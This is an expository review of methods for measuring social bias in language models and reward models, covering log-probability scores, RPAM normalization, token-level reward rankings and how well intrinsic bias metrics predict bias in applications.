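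Hiding the trait word doesn't give a perfectly neutral baseline. When Kurita and colleagues scored 234 positive and 292 negative character traits, 80.0% of the positive ones leaned male, and so did 78.9% of the negative ones. They took this as proof that BERT strongly favors male pronouns, but the division should have removed any general preference of that kind. Perhaps BERT gives *she* a higher probability when both words are hidden than when the trait is visible, which would push the scores of nearly all traits towards male. The small difference between the two lists is little evidence that BERT associates either gender with better traits.

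They also compared the score with WEAT on five of the 2017 tests. At the 0.01 level, the log-probability score gave significant results on all five, and cosine similarities from BERT gave none. The comparison isn't quite fair. For race, the cosine effect size was larger (1.00 against 0.89), but BERT's vocabulary had only five of the African American names, so there were few names to shuffle. The log-probability test replaced the names with *black* and *white* and shuffled the attribute words instead. Its p-value therefore reflects how much the individual pleasant and unpleasant words vary, which is an advantage when studying word lists.

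Correcting for the frequency of *he* doesn't account for real differences between men and women. *Hurtful Words* (2020) applied the score to a model trained on hospital notes and warned that a significant result need not mean unintended bias, since many illnesses are more common in one sex. It therefore checked how common each condition is in men and women, using the medical literature and the hospital's own records.

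### RPAM's softmax over the list

Hodel and colleagues give the model a target and read its logits for the words on the list. They then apply softmax to those words alone. With $C$ for all the listed words and $z(v,t)$ for the logit of word $v$ after target $t$,

$$q(v,t) = \frac{e^{z(v,t)}}{\sum_{u \in C} e^{z(u,t)}}.$$

The score of a target is the mean of $q$ over the pleasant words minus its mean over the unpleasant ones:

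$$s(t) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} q(a,t) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} q(b,t).$$

The model predicts what follows one of two templates. Single words use `These words are associated: [target] and`, while phrases and sentences use `This sentence and this word are associated: "This is [target]" and "`. The second template ends with an opening quotation mark, so the listed word follows without a leading space and often has a different token than in the first.

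The rescaling step comes from an earlier method by Schick, Udupa and Schütze that compares the only two possible answers to the question of whether a text is toxic. A list of 50 evaluative words, however, covers very little of what could follow "lake and".

Here is a small example with two pleasant and two unpleasant words. The probabilities are invented.

| | *lake* | *stress* |
|---|---|---|
| *health* (pleasant) | 0.0004 | 0.0100 |
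| *love* (pleasant) | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| *death* (unpleasant) | 0.0001 | 0.0030 |
| *sickness* (unpleasant) | 0.0001 | 0.0060 |
| Total on the list | 0.0010 | 0.0200 |
| Difference of mean probabilities | 0.0003 | 0.0010 |
| RPAM score | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Difference of mean log-probabilities | 1.39 | −0.29 |

After *lake*, the four words have shares of 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10, so the RPAM score is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. After *stress*, the shares are 0.50, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, so the score is 0.275 − 0.225 = 0.05. The raw probabilities instead rank *stress* above *lake*. People write about stress in connection with both health and sickness, so the model is 20 times as likely to continue with one of the four words after *stress* as after *lake*.

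The general rule takes two lines. Write $p(v \mid t)$ for the ordinary probability, $M(t)$ for the total on the list, and $D(t)$ for the difference of mean probabilities. Each share is the ordinary probability divided by the total, so

$$q(v,t) = \frac{p(v \mid t)}{M(t)} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad D(t) = M(t)\,s(t).$$

For *stress*, 0.0200 × 0.05 = 0.0010, as in the table. A raw difference depends on both the balance between pleasant and unpleasant words and how likely the model is to use any word on the list. Normalizing removes the second factor.

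The mean log-probability score does not have this problem, because $\log M(t)$ cancels between the two lists just as $\log Z$ does. The last row of the table is therefore the same with or without normalization.

RPAM is also close to a score from the four-word example at the start. If the lists have $n$ words each and the pleasant words' shares add up to $P_A$, then

$$s(t) = \frac{2P_A - 1}{n}.$$

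The RPAM score increases with the log of the ratio of summed pleasant to summed unpleasant probabilities, so the two scores rank targets identically. Words split into several tokens, about 5% of the words in GPT-2, are an exception because RPAM combines their pieces by a rule that doesn't preserve the sum. Like any summed score, RPAM therefore depends mostly on the common words, so *love*, *family* and *death* can easily outweigh *caress* and *filth*.

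### With and without normalization

Hodel and colleagues used GPT-2 and human ratings of how pleasant 399 words are to test the effect of normalizing. The table gives the correlation between the ratings and the scores.

| Template | With normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.79 | −0.37 |
| Phrases and sentences | 0.85 | 0.02 |

They describe the right-hand column as using "absolute" probabilities, which fits $D(t)$ and makes it unlikely that "without normalization" means raw logits. If it did, the column would show the mean log-probability score failing badly.

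The identity shows how the correlation can be −0.37 even though the score subtracts unpleasant words from pleasant ones. If the common pleasant words outweigh the unpleasant ones after nearly every target, $s(t)$ is nearly always positive, and $D(t)$ mostly follows the total. Unpleasant targets will then score higher if, like *stress*, they make the listed words more likely. The published correlations don't show whether this happened in GPT-2.

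Hodel and colleagues credit the improvement to relative comparison, which they connect with findings in psychology. They call the version without normalization "akin to" Kurita's score, and count Hofmann and colleagues' dialect score among the methods that lack normalization. But both of those scores take logarithms of ratios, whereas the version without normalization is a plain difference of probabilities. The experiment shows that such a difference is a bad score. Because it didn't test a difference of mean log-probabilities, the most obvious competitor, we can't conclude that RPAM is better than that.

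The single-word version of WEAT, another old formula, would also have worked. It divides the difference between the two means by the standard deviation across the listed words. Multiplying every probability by the same total, $M(t)$, scales the difference and the standard deviation equally, so $M(t)$ cancels. If RPAM's pleasantness score had included that division, the two columns would be identical.

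### The 1986 pleasantness ratings

The ratings come from *Words high and low in pleasantness* by Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji (1986). They began with 1,545 words they expected people to like or dislike, and had students rate them from 1 to 5. They kept the 129 words with averages above 4.25 and the 145 below 2.00, and added 125 nouns so that not every word would be extreme. Another 76 students then rated all 399. The average ratings from men and women correlated at 0.99, so the benchmark is very reliable.

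It is also an easy benchmark. More than two thirds of the words were chosen because they were very pleasant or very unpleasant, so a score that only separates words like *love* from words like *vomit* will correlate well with the ratings. The 0.79 and 0.85 are Pearson correlations, which this kind of separation raises. Rank correlations, which give more weight to the order within each cluster, were 0.67 and 0.72 for the same scores. Pleasant words were also more familiar to the students (a correlation of 0.46), so partly measuring word frequency would raise a score's correlation with the ratings.

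The rated words and the scoring words overlap. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, picked their 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from these ratings. RPAM uses those lists to score the 399 words, so it scores *love* with a list that includes *love*. This affects up to 50 of the 399 words, and dropping them would have been a simple precaution.

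Older methods do about as well. In *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020) scored the same words with the same lists, using cosine similarity in seven ordinary word embeddings, and got correlations of 0.82 to 0.88. For GPT-2, Hodel and colleagues report beating a previous best of 0.76 from *VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022), but that figure comes from the model's top layer. At layer 8, Wolfe and Caliskan reached 0.87 with the plain context "This is" followed by the word, after removing two dominant directions from the embeddings. They also report 0.90, but with sentences chosen to match each word's human rating. RPAM doesn't set a record, but it brings next-token probabilities up to the level of embeddings, which is useful for anyone who needs a score from the output.

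### Ten associations and the model's own ratings

RPAM also gave the expected sign on all ten WEAT tests in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. Hodel and colleagues summarize this as a perfect score of 1.0 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. But people are known to have all ten associations, so a false alarm was impossible, and a method that labeled every test "biased" would get the same score. Six of the ten tests also use pleasant and unpleasant words, so they aren't independent. The result is good evidence that RPAM picks up familiar associations. A test with two groups that shouldn't differ would show whether it also finds associations that aren't there.

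To compare RPAM with what a model writes, Hodel and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate the words from the 1986 study from 1 to 5, with instructions adapted from that study. The model's written ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its RPAM scores, and correlated at 0.89 with the ratings American students gave in 1986. The students' ratings therefore predicted the model's written ratings better than the scores computed from its own probabilities did.

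Some agreement between RPAM and the written ratings is bound to arise because both agree with people. RPAM's rank correlation with the students was about 0.70 for this model. From the three correlations, one can calculate how closely RPAM follows the written ratings once the students' ratings are held constant:

$$\frac{0.73 - 0.70 \times 0.89}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.70^2)(1 - 0.89^2)}} \approx 0.33.$$

RPAM captures something particular to the model, but much less than 0.73 suggests. Bias research aims to learn about a particular model, not about opinions that nearly everyone shares, so the smaller number is arguably the relevant one.

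The gap is similar for film reviews. Hodel and colleagues split the reviews into positive and negative at the median RPAM score rather than at zero. The labels Mistral-7B wrote matched RPAM's with an F1 score of 0.74 and the human labels with 0.93. A version of GPT-2 scored 0.92 on both, but it had already been fine-tuned on the same collection of reviews.

These item-by-item comparisons mostly use non-social material, such as *lake*, *stress* and opinions about films. Nobody asked the models to write judgements of the groups in the WEAT tests, so the experiments don't show that RPAM predicts social bias in generated text, something earlier scores often failed to do.

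Hodel and colleagues chose their templates by starting from a prompt about antonyms, trying variations on GPT-2, and keeping those that agreed best with human word ratings and the WEAT associations. They then validated the method on the same kinds of data, so the GPT-2 results are probably somewhat too good. The Mistral results are more reliable in this respect because they didn't tune the templates on either Mistral model. Even so, the choice of template matters a great deal. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation with the pleasantness ratings was 0.71 with the single-word template and 0.56 with the sentence template. For groups of five words joined by "and", the correlations were 0.44 and 0.77 respectively. The recommended template for single words isn't always the better choice, since the sentence template did slightly better on them in both GPT-2 and Mistral-7B.

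The models are old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the Mistral models that the paper describes as "state-of-the-art" date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters. RPAM also needs the logits of every listed word, which companies don't always provide.

### How each word depends on the rest of the list

In the table of four words, *health* has a share of 0.40 after *lake* and 0.50 after *stress*, so RPAM associates it more with stress. Suppose *anxiety* replaces *death* on the list, with a probability of 0.0001 after *lake* and 0.0230 after *stress*. The total after *lake* doesn't change, but the total after *stress* doubles to 0.0400. The share of *health* after *stress* falls to 0.25, and RPAM now associates *health* more with lakes, even though the model and its probability for *health* in each prompt haven't changed.

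Replacing a word under RPAM changes every word's contribution to the score, and by a different factor for each target, whereas with mean log-probabilities it changes only the replaced word's contribution. A researcher therefore can't compare the share of *love* on WEAT's 25-word lists with its share on the 8-word lists, although the word appears on both. Dropping a word because a new model splits it into several tokens also changes the shares of the remaining words.

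Normalizing also makes the size of a difference depend on word base rates. Suppose one group's name raises the odds of a pleasant word against an unpleasant one by 65% compared with another group's. If the pleasant words start with half the total probability, their share rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If they start with 90% because they are much more common, their share rises from 0.90 to 0.94. The second increase is about a third as large as the first, although the association is 0.50 on the log scale in both cases. The WEAT version of RPAM divides by the spread of the targets' scores, which removes much of this distortion but brings back the problems of that effect size.

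Despite this dependence, Hodel and colleagues didn't try other evaluative words for the pleasantness or film-review tests. Their WEAT tests include the 8-word lists, so the simplest check would have been to score the 399 words with those too.

GPT-4's results in the dialect study depend on the list for the same reason. Restricting the model to the 37 adjectives has the same effect as a softmax over the list. Suppose *lazy* has an ordinary probability of 0.002 after a tweet in African American English and 0.001 after its translation, which gives a score of 0.69. If the probabilities of all 37 adjectives add up to 0.10 after the tweet and 0.05 after the translation, the share of *lazy* is 0.02 both times and its score is zero. The order of the adjectives stays the same, but a positive score means that an adjective became more likely relative to the list as a whole, while for the other models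 it means that the adjective itself became more likely.

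## Reward models scored on every word in their vocabulary

Scoring every word in the vocabulary would remove the need to choose a list. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* does this for reward models, which developers use to grade a chat model's answers during training. The method avoids several problems of word-list scores, but someone still has to interpret a ranking of more than 100,000 tokens, usually by using word lists again.

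### How a reward model scores an answer

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have chosen the better answer in each pair. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

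$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. As with logits, only the differences between scores matter, because the zero point is arbitrary. One of the ten models in the study gives the tokens an average score of 16.6 and another gives them −30.4, so the researchers mostly compare ranks.

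A reward model typically computes its score as a dot product, $r = h \cdot u$, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer and $u$ is a direction learned from human preferences. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, is organised around this direction. The mean-logit score in the first section has the same form, but its direction is the difference between the average embeddings of two word lists.

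A reward model also grades each answer in a separate run, so near-synonyms such as *glad* and *delighted* don't compete for probability. Adding a word to the set doesn't change any other word's score.

### The greatest thing ever

The researchers used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method, called exhaustive token search, required scoring about 128,000 answers for each model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Google's Gemma 2. The tokens include pieces of words, computer code, emoji and blank space. Nine of the models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

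The table's middle column merges different spellings of a word, such as *LOVE* and *Love*. The last column gives examples from the twenty lowest-scoring tokens.

| Reward model | Highest-scoring words | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | love, joy, potential | assaulted, airlines, semesters |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | love, joy, happiness | underage, kidnap, segregation |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | love, life, joy | underage, harass, nazis |
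| GRM-Gemma2-2B | love, felicity, sonder | rape, Hitler, murderers |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | life, love, disputed | opioids, racism, Syria |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | love, life, happiness | racist, the Persian words for *war* and *countries* |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | love, life, happiness | fascism, covid, swear words |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | love, an end-of-text marker, subjective | genocide, Hitler, manslaughter |
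| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom, love, life | pieces of code, jihadists, homosexuals |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | love, happiness, life | racism, Democrats, Republicans |

*Love* scores highest in eight of the ten models, including four of the six built on Llama. The models differ more in their lowest-scoring words, which relate to violence in some models and to code or politics in others. Some low-scoring words, such as *airlines* and *semesters*, would not occur to anyone compiling a negative list by hand. Among the high-scoring words, *sonder*, coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, would be an unlikely choice for a positive list.

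The researchers compare two models from the same developer and describe the top words of GRM-Llama3.2-3B, such as *freedom*, *opportunity*, *discovery* and *experience*, as more individualistic than the *love*, *wonder* and *hope* of GRM-Gemma2-2B. But the Llama model's top twenty also include *love*, *connection*, *unity* and *loyalty*, and a reader who noticed those words first could have described the ranking quite differently.

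Looking only at the extremes also makes the results more vulnerable to random error. If every token's score includes a random error drawn from a bell curve, the largest of 128,000 errors will typically be more than four standard deviations above the average. The top of the ranking therefore contains some tokens that people would value highly and some whose scores were raised by chance. When the researchers had the models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts, *unconditional love* came first in five models, but GRM-Llama3-8B put *sports bra* first and ArmoRM put the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

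### Sentiment lexicons and the worst thing ever

The researchers used two existing sentiment lexicons to look for patterns shared by the full rankings. AFINN-111 gives each word a value from −5 to 5, while Bing labels words positive or negative. With both lexicons, positive words received higher rewards than negative words as answers to the "greatest thing" question. In eight of the ten models, rewards also rose more steeply with AFINN values among positive words than among negative words, so in those models rewards differ more between words like *good* and *superb* than between words like *bad* and *terrible*.

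Changing "greatest" to "worst" in the prompt reversed the link, so negative words scored higher than positive ones. On average, the steeper slope also moved to the negative words, though this happened in only five of the ten models. A high reward therefore means that a word is a good answer to the question, as *despair* is only when the prompt says "worst". A score based on lists of positive and negative words would change sign between the two prompts even though the model was the same.

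Many tokens score badly under both the "best" and "worst" prompts, and a few score well under both, including *depends*, *impossible* and *sonder*. Subtracting a token's "worst" score from its "best" score isolates its valence, which is high for words like *joy* and low for words like *cruelty*. Adding the two scores shows which tokens a model rewards or penalizes regardless of the question.

### Names of social groups

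Many of the tokens with the lowest sums are names of social groups. Among the tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share, the lowest in GRM-Llama3.2-3B is *homosexual*, followed by *gays*. In GRM-Gemma2-2B the lowest is *Jews*, and the bottom twenty also include *Africans*, *Asians*, *Hispanics*, *Palestinians*, *whites* and *Germans*.

These models give group names such as *Jews* low scores as both the greatest and the worst thing ever. A model biased against a group should score its name high as the worst thing, so the models are probably penalizing any mention of groups in such answers. A test that used only the "greatest thing" prompt could mistake this for hostility. The researchers suggest that group names appear unusually often in the answers people rejected during safety training, though they did not check the training data. They call the result linguistic erasure and consider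 it harmful in its own right, because a chat model trained on these scores could learn to avoid mentioning the groups.

Users of EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had compared pairs of items taken from Wikipedia, ranked "Black people" about 203rd of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users are not a representative sample, and they were asked "Which do you rank higher?" while the models had to name the greatest thing, person or concept ever. Overall, the models' rankings agreed modestly with the users' rankings, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.29, compared with 0.55 between models.

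### Rewards for common words

Reward models give common words higher rewards, even though they don't predict the next word and word base rates therefore have no obvious way to affect their scores. For each model and prompt, the researchers regressed reward on the logarithm of a word's frequency in English, first without controls and then controlling for the word's sentiment value. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significant positive frequency effect.

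| Prompt | Frequency alone | After control for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

When the question is about the best thing, common words score well partly because positive words are more common than negative ones. Controlling for sentiment removes that part of their advantage. When the question is about the worst thing, the same tendency lowers common words' scores and hides some of the frequency effect. The counts changed as expected under this explanation.

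The researchers compare the effect to the human tendency to like familiar things, and suspect that it comes from the language models on which the reward models are built. The evidence is much better for "worst" than for "best", where the effect survived in only two models. Counts of significant results also don't show how large the effect is. The second regression presumably uses far fewer words, since it includes only those with a sentiment value, and this alone could make some effects lose significance. Still, a list of common evaluative words would probably earn somewhat higher rewards than a list of rare ones with the same meaning.

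### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the contrast between *freedom* and *love* further in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asking whether reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in what they value. They used two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated, rather than interpreting the top words themselves. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals (*freedom*, *success*, *ability*), and communion, the forming of relationships (*love*, *family*, *friendship*). The second edition of the Moral Foundations Dictionary has words for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

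The Big Two dictionary was compiled by experts but still needed some hand-picking, because it contains stems such as *achiev\**, where the asterisk stands for any ending. Completing them automatically would have added *winter* and *wing* to agency under *win\** and grouped *compass* with *compassionate*. Christian and colleagues instead wrote out plausible completions by hand, which gave 963 words, 162 of them nouns. The paper's main text gives 263 as the number of Big Two words in the experiment, but its appendix describes using the 162 nouns.

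They tested the same ten reward models with 54 prompts. Half asked for something good and half for something bad, and each half combined three adjectives (such as *best*, *greatest* and *most good*), three endings (*ever*, *of all time*, *in the world*) and three ways of requesting a single word. The prompts within each half are close paraphrases, so they test whether the result depends on wording but not whether it extends to other kinds of question.

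With positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed with negative prompts. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the family that ranked the words higher would show a higher rank than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

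The reversal is the best part of the design. If Llama-based models gave agency words higher rewards merely because the words were common in Llama's training text, they would rank those words higher as answers to both questions. Word frequency and tokenization stay the same for both questions, so they can't easily explain a difference that changes sign with the question.

The moral foundations results look weaker by this standard. With positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed with negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect something about the words themselves rather than how the models rate the concepts they stand for.

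Llama-based reward models favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. In both families, communion words outnumber agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama-based models and five to zero for Gemma-based models. Family is also confounded with size across the ten models, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion.

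### From 162 nouns to 82

If the difference comes from the underlying language models, it should appear in their next-token probabilities before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B and found the same pattern, including the reversal, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

The single-token rule discussed in the section on names applies to this comparison. Only 82 of the 162 Big Two nouns, in lowercase, are tokens in both vocabularies, so about half dropped out.

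In the significance tests, the sample is the set of prompts. Each prompt contributes the median rank of the agency nouns and the median rank of the communion nouns in each model. A tiny p-value therefore shows that the pattern holds across paraphrases of the question but, as with WEAT, not that it would hold for other words.

### *Freedom* and *Love* without a list

To check the result without a dictionary, Christian and colleagues compared the two models on every token they share. Their starting point is the theory of training with rewards. If training turns a model with probabilities $p$ into one with probabilities $q$, and a constant $\beta$ controls how strongly rewards count, the reward for a token $w$ must have been

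$$r(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} + \text{constant}.$$

The same formula can describe any two models, even if neither came from the other. With Gemma as $p$ and Llama as $q$, it gives the rewards that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

In practice, the log-ratio puts junk at the top. A model gives tiny probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens it would never produce, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be enormous. The mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR) corrects this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

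$$\text{MWLR}(w) = \frac{p(w) + q(w)}{2}\,\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}.$$

These invented probabilities show the difference.

| Token | Gemma | Llama | Log-ratio | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible answer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| A piece of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.000000001 | 6.91 | 0.0000000035 |

The log-ratio ranks the piece of code far above the answer, although neither model would write the code once in a million attempts. MWLR gives it a score close to zero.

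To validate the measure, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to answer the positive prompts with ten words for authority, such as *obedience* and *hierarchy*. They then tested which of eight formulas could find those words by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. They report in the main text that MWLR beat every alternative, but according to the appendix, weighting by the second model's probability alone did equally well. They chose MWLR because swapping the two models only reverses its sign. The test suits formulas that weight by probability, because fine-tuning had made the ten words the model's most likely answers. It doesn't show that MWLR would detect a subtle shift among less likely words.

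For the "greatest thing" prompt, *Freedom* has the highest MWLR of all 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50, so it distinguishes Llama from Gemma more than any other token. *Love* is second from the bottom at −0.39, just above a formatting mark for bold text. This supports the dictionary result well, because no one chose the words in advance. *Freedom* scored higher than *Love* in all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models, and *Love* was always one of the bottom two tokens.

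The check is not fully independent, because the two reward models that first suggested the contrast were built on models from the same two families, and Christian and colleagues chose the Big Two dictionary after seeing the contrast. The 21 combinations also reuse ten models and one prompt. The gap between the two words mostly grows with model size, but because MWLR multiplies by probability, the gap would also grow if larger models concentrated their probability on fewer answers.

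### Lib, Har and Wis

Seven of the fifteen tokens at Llama's end of the ranking are recognizable answers: *Freedom*, *Friend*, *Information*, *Beauty*, *Knowledge*, *Free* and *Discovery*. The others are a quotation mark, fragments such as *Lib*, *Har*, *Wis*, *Cur* and *Un*, and *That*, which probably opens a longer reply.

*Lib*, *Har* and *Wis* are presumably the starts of *Liberty*, *Harmony* and *Wisdom*. A dictionary of whole words can't count these fragments. Even if it could, they wouldn't all support the same conclusion, because *Har* and *Friend* (perhaps the start of *Friendship*) suggest communion but appear at Llama's end.

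Tokenization could explain this. Suppose both models answer *Harmony* 10% of the time, but Gemma has a single token for the word and Llama has to begin with *Har*. The comparison then leaves out the token that holds Gemma's 10%. If Gemma gives *Har* a probability of 0.00001, the MWLR of *Har* is 0.05 × log(10,000) = 0.46, nearly as high as the real score of *Freedom*, even though both models answer *Harmony* equally often. Weighting by probability removes junk tokens but doesn't correct for different vocabularies. It would be fairer to compare the total probability of each complete answer, however each model splits it into tokens.

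### Training on the same preferences

The reward models on the leaderboard differ in both their base models and their training data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and human preference data for both. They used one dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another.

With the 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training, narrowed during the first third, and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as *choice* and lowered *neighbors* and *volunteers*, while the Llama-based model raised *families* and *marriages* and lowered *accuracy* and *decision*. More data helped mitigate the difference, and about 100,000 pairs seemed to be enough.

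This is the strongest evidence that the base model causes the difference, since everything else was the same. It also qualifies the paper's description of the bias as "surprisingly durable", which two other results support better. A reward model built on Qwen, another model family, leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. The published GRM models, which include both models in the original contrast between *freedom* and *love*, still differed after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

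### Single words and whole answers

Reward models normally grade whole answers, so a one-word reply to a question about the greatest thing ever is an unusual input. The 2025 study also searched for longer answers with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The highest-scoring answers it found were barely grammatical. One that scored 9.68 contained the phrase "imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", while the best single token scored less than 5 in the same model. A chat model would be unlikely to write such an answer, so the highest-scoring answers are a poor guide to what training will produce.

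Scoring whole sentences can also lead to different conclusions about bias than scoring single words. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared the rewards for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in five models, two of which were among the ten above. The models generally scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and occupation. A model that gives a group's name a low score as a one-word answer therefore doesn't necessarily reward stereotypes about that group, though it may. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used opinions on controversial topics and found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

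Exhaustive search postpones the choice of words. In the emotion study, Venkatesh had to choose the fixed anchor lists before measuring anything. Here the researcher measures first and sorts the tokens into categories afterwards, which at least leaves the full ranking for others to sort differently. But *Beauty* and *Information*, both near Llama's end of the ranking, don't clearly belong to either agency or communion. Using a dictionary with a category for knowledge, the researcher might have found that *Information*, *Knowledge*, *Discovery* and *Wis* were the main difference between the models.

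## Word-list scores checked against other measures and behaviour

Researchers test the predictive validity of a word-list score by comparing it with the model's behaviour. They call a bias score intrinsic if it comes from a model's embeddings or probabilities, and extrinsic if it comes from the model's performance in an application. In early work on removing bias from embeddings, researchers often assumed that lowering an intrinsic score such as WEAT would make applications fairer.

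### WEAT and errors in applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption on hundreds of trained models. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, measured their bias with WEAT, and used each one in a system that either worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They measured application bias as the gap between groups in precision (how often a system's positive answers are right) or recall (how many of the true cases it finds).

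To test whether the two measures are correlated, the researchers made some embeddings more biased and others less, either by deleting up to 5% of the training text or by adjusting the finished embedding. To reduce bias, for example, they deleted sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" or moved *she* away from *housekeeper*.

No correlation between WEAT and application bias held across the tasks. The clearest correlation, for pronouns with word2vec, was moderate and positive, but it disappeared with fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT and application bias measured by recall rose together when the researchers adjusted finished embeddings, but moved in opposite directions when they changed the training text. Changing only the embedding method could reverse the application bias. Before any adjustment, detectors using fastText had 10 points higher precision for hate speech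 against men than for hate speech against women, while those using word2vec had 4 points lower precision.

Part of the failure may come from a mismatch in topic between the word lists and the applications. The English WEAT lists covered careers, science, the arts and family, which have little to do with recognizing abuse of women. The pronoun test used occupations, so it matched the lists most closely, and it also gave the best correlation. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, argue that mismatched designs hid a real link in earlier work. If so, a score may predict bias only in applications that involve nearly the same words, which falls well short of a general measure of bias.

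The Spanish experiments also needed new lists. An existing translation of WEAT kept names such as *Amy*, which sound upper-class in Spanish. Nearly all its nouns for science and the arts were also grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender lie closer together in an embedding, so the translated test would have partly measured grammatical gender. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

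Few applications now use these embeddings, but later studies of language models mostly reached the same conclusion. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) cites six comparisons of intrinsic and extrinsic measures, including this one, and reports that the intrinsic measures were mostly of little use for predicting bias in applications.

### The same stereotypes scored in two ways

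A fairer comparison keeps the stereotypes the same and changes only the measure. Felkner, Lim and May (2025) did this in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, using 173 harmful statements about LGBTQ+ people from a survey of the community, such as "is a danger to children". These statements serve the same purpose as a negative word list.

The token-probability measure compares two sentences that differ only in the group they name. As in AmchiBias, the bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence is more likely, and 50% indicates no preference. Here the stereotypical sentence is the one about the LGBTQ+ group. Unlike AmchiBias, this measure counts only the words that the two sentences share, which leaves out the probability of the group's name.

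The second measure uses textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given "James is queer", the model assigns probabilities to three verdicts on "James is a danger to children": it follows, it contradicts the first sentence, or neither. The correct verdict is always "neither". The main version of the score repeats this with "James is heterosexual" and counts how often "it follows" is more probable given "James is queer" than given "James is heterosexual".

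Felkner and colleagues tested nine versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, along with two debiased copies of each. Earlier researchers had made the copies by training the models further on news about LGBTQ+ people or on tweets from the community. Here are the average scores across the nine models.

| Measure | Original models | Debiased with news | Debiased with tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 67.1% | 55.6% | 48.0% |
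| Entailment | 63.4% | 63.3% | 61.9% |

The tweets removed the bias measured by token probability but barely changed the bias measured by entailment. In one large BERT model, news text lowered the token-probability score from 70.7% to 58.5% and raised the entailment score from 63.2% to 79.5%.

Felkner and colleagues conclude that entailment is better at finding stereotypes that debiasing missed, especially those about drug use and about being unnatural. That is plausible, but the order of training may also explain the result. After debiasing the models, the researchers trained them on about 400,000 general entailment examples to prepare them for the entailment test, which may have undone some of the debiasing. The main entailment score also counts tiny differences. If a model gives "it follows" a probability of 0.0002 for one premise and 0.0001 for the other, the case counts as biased, even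 though the model's answer is in effect "neither" both times.

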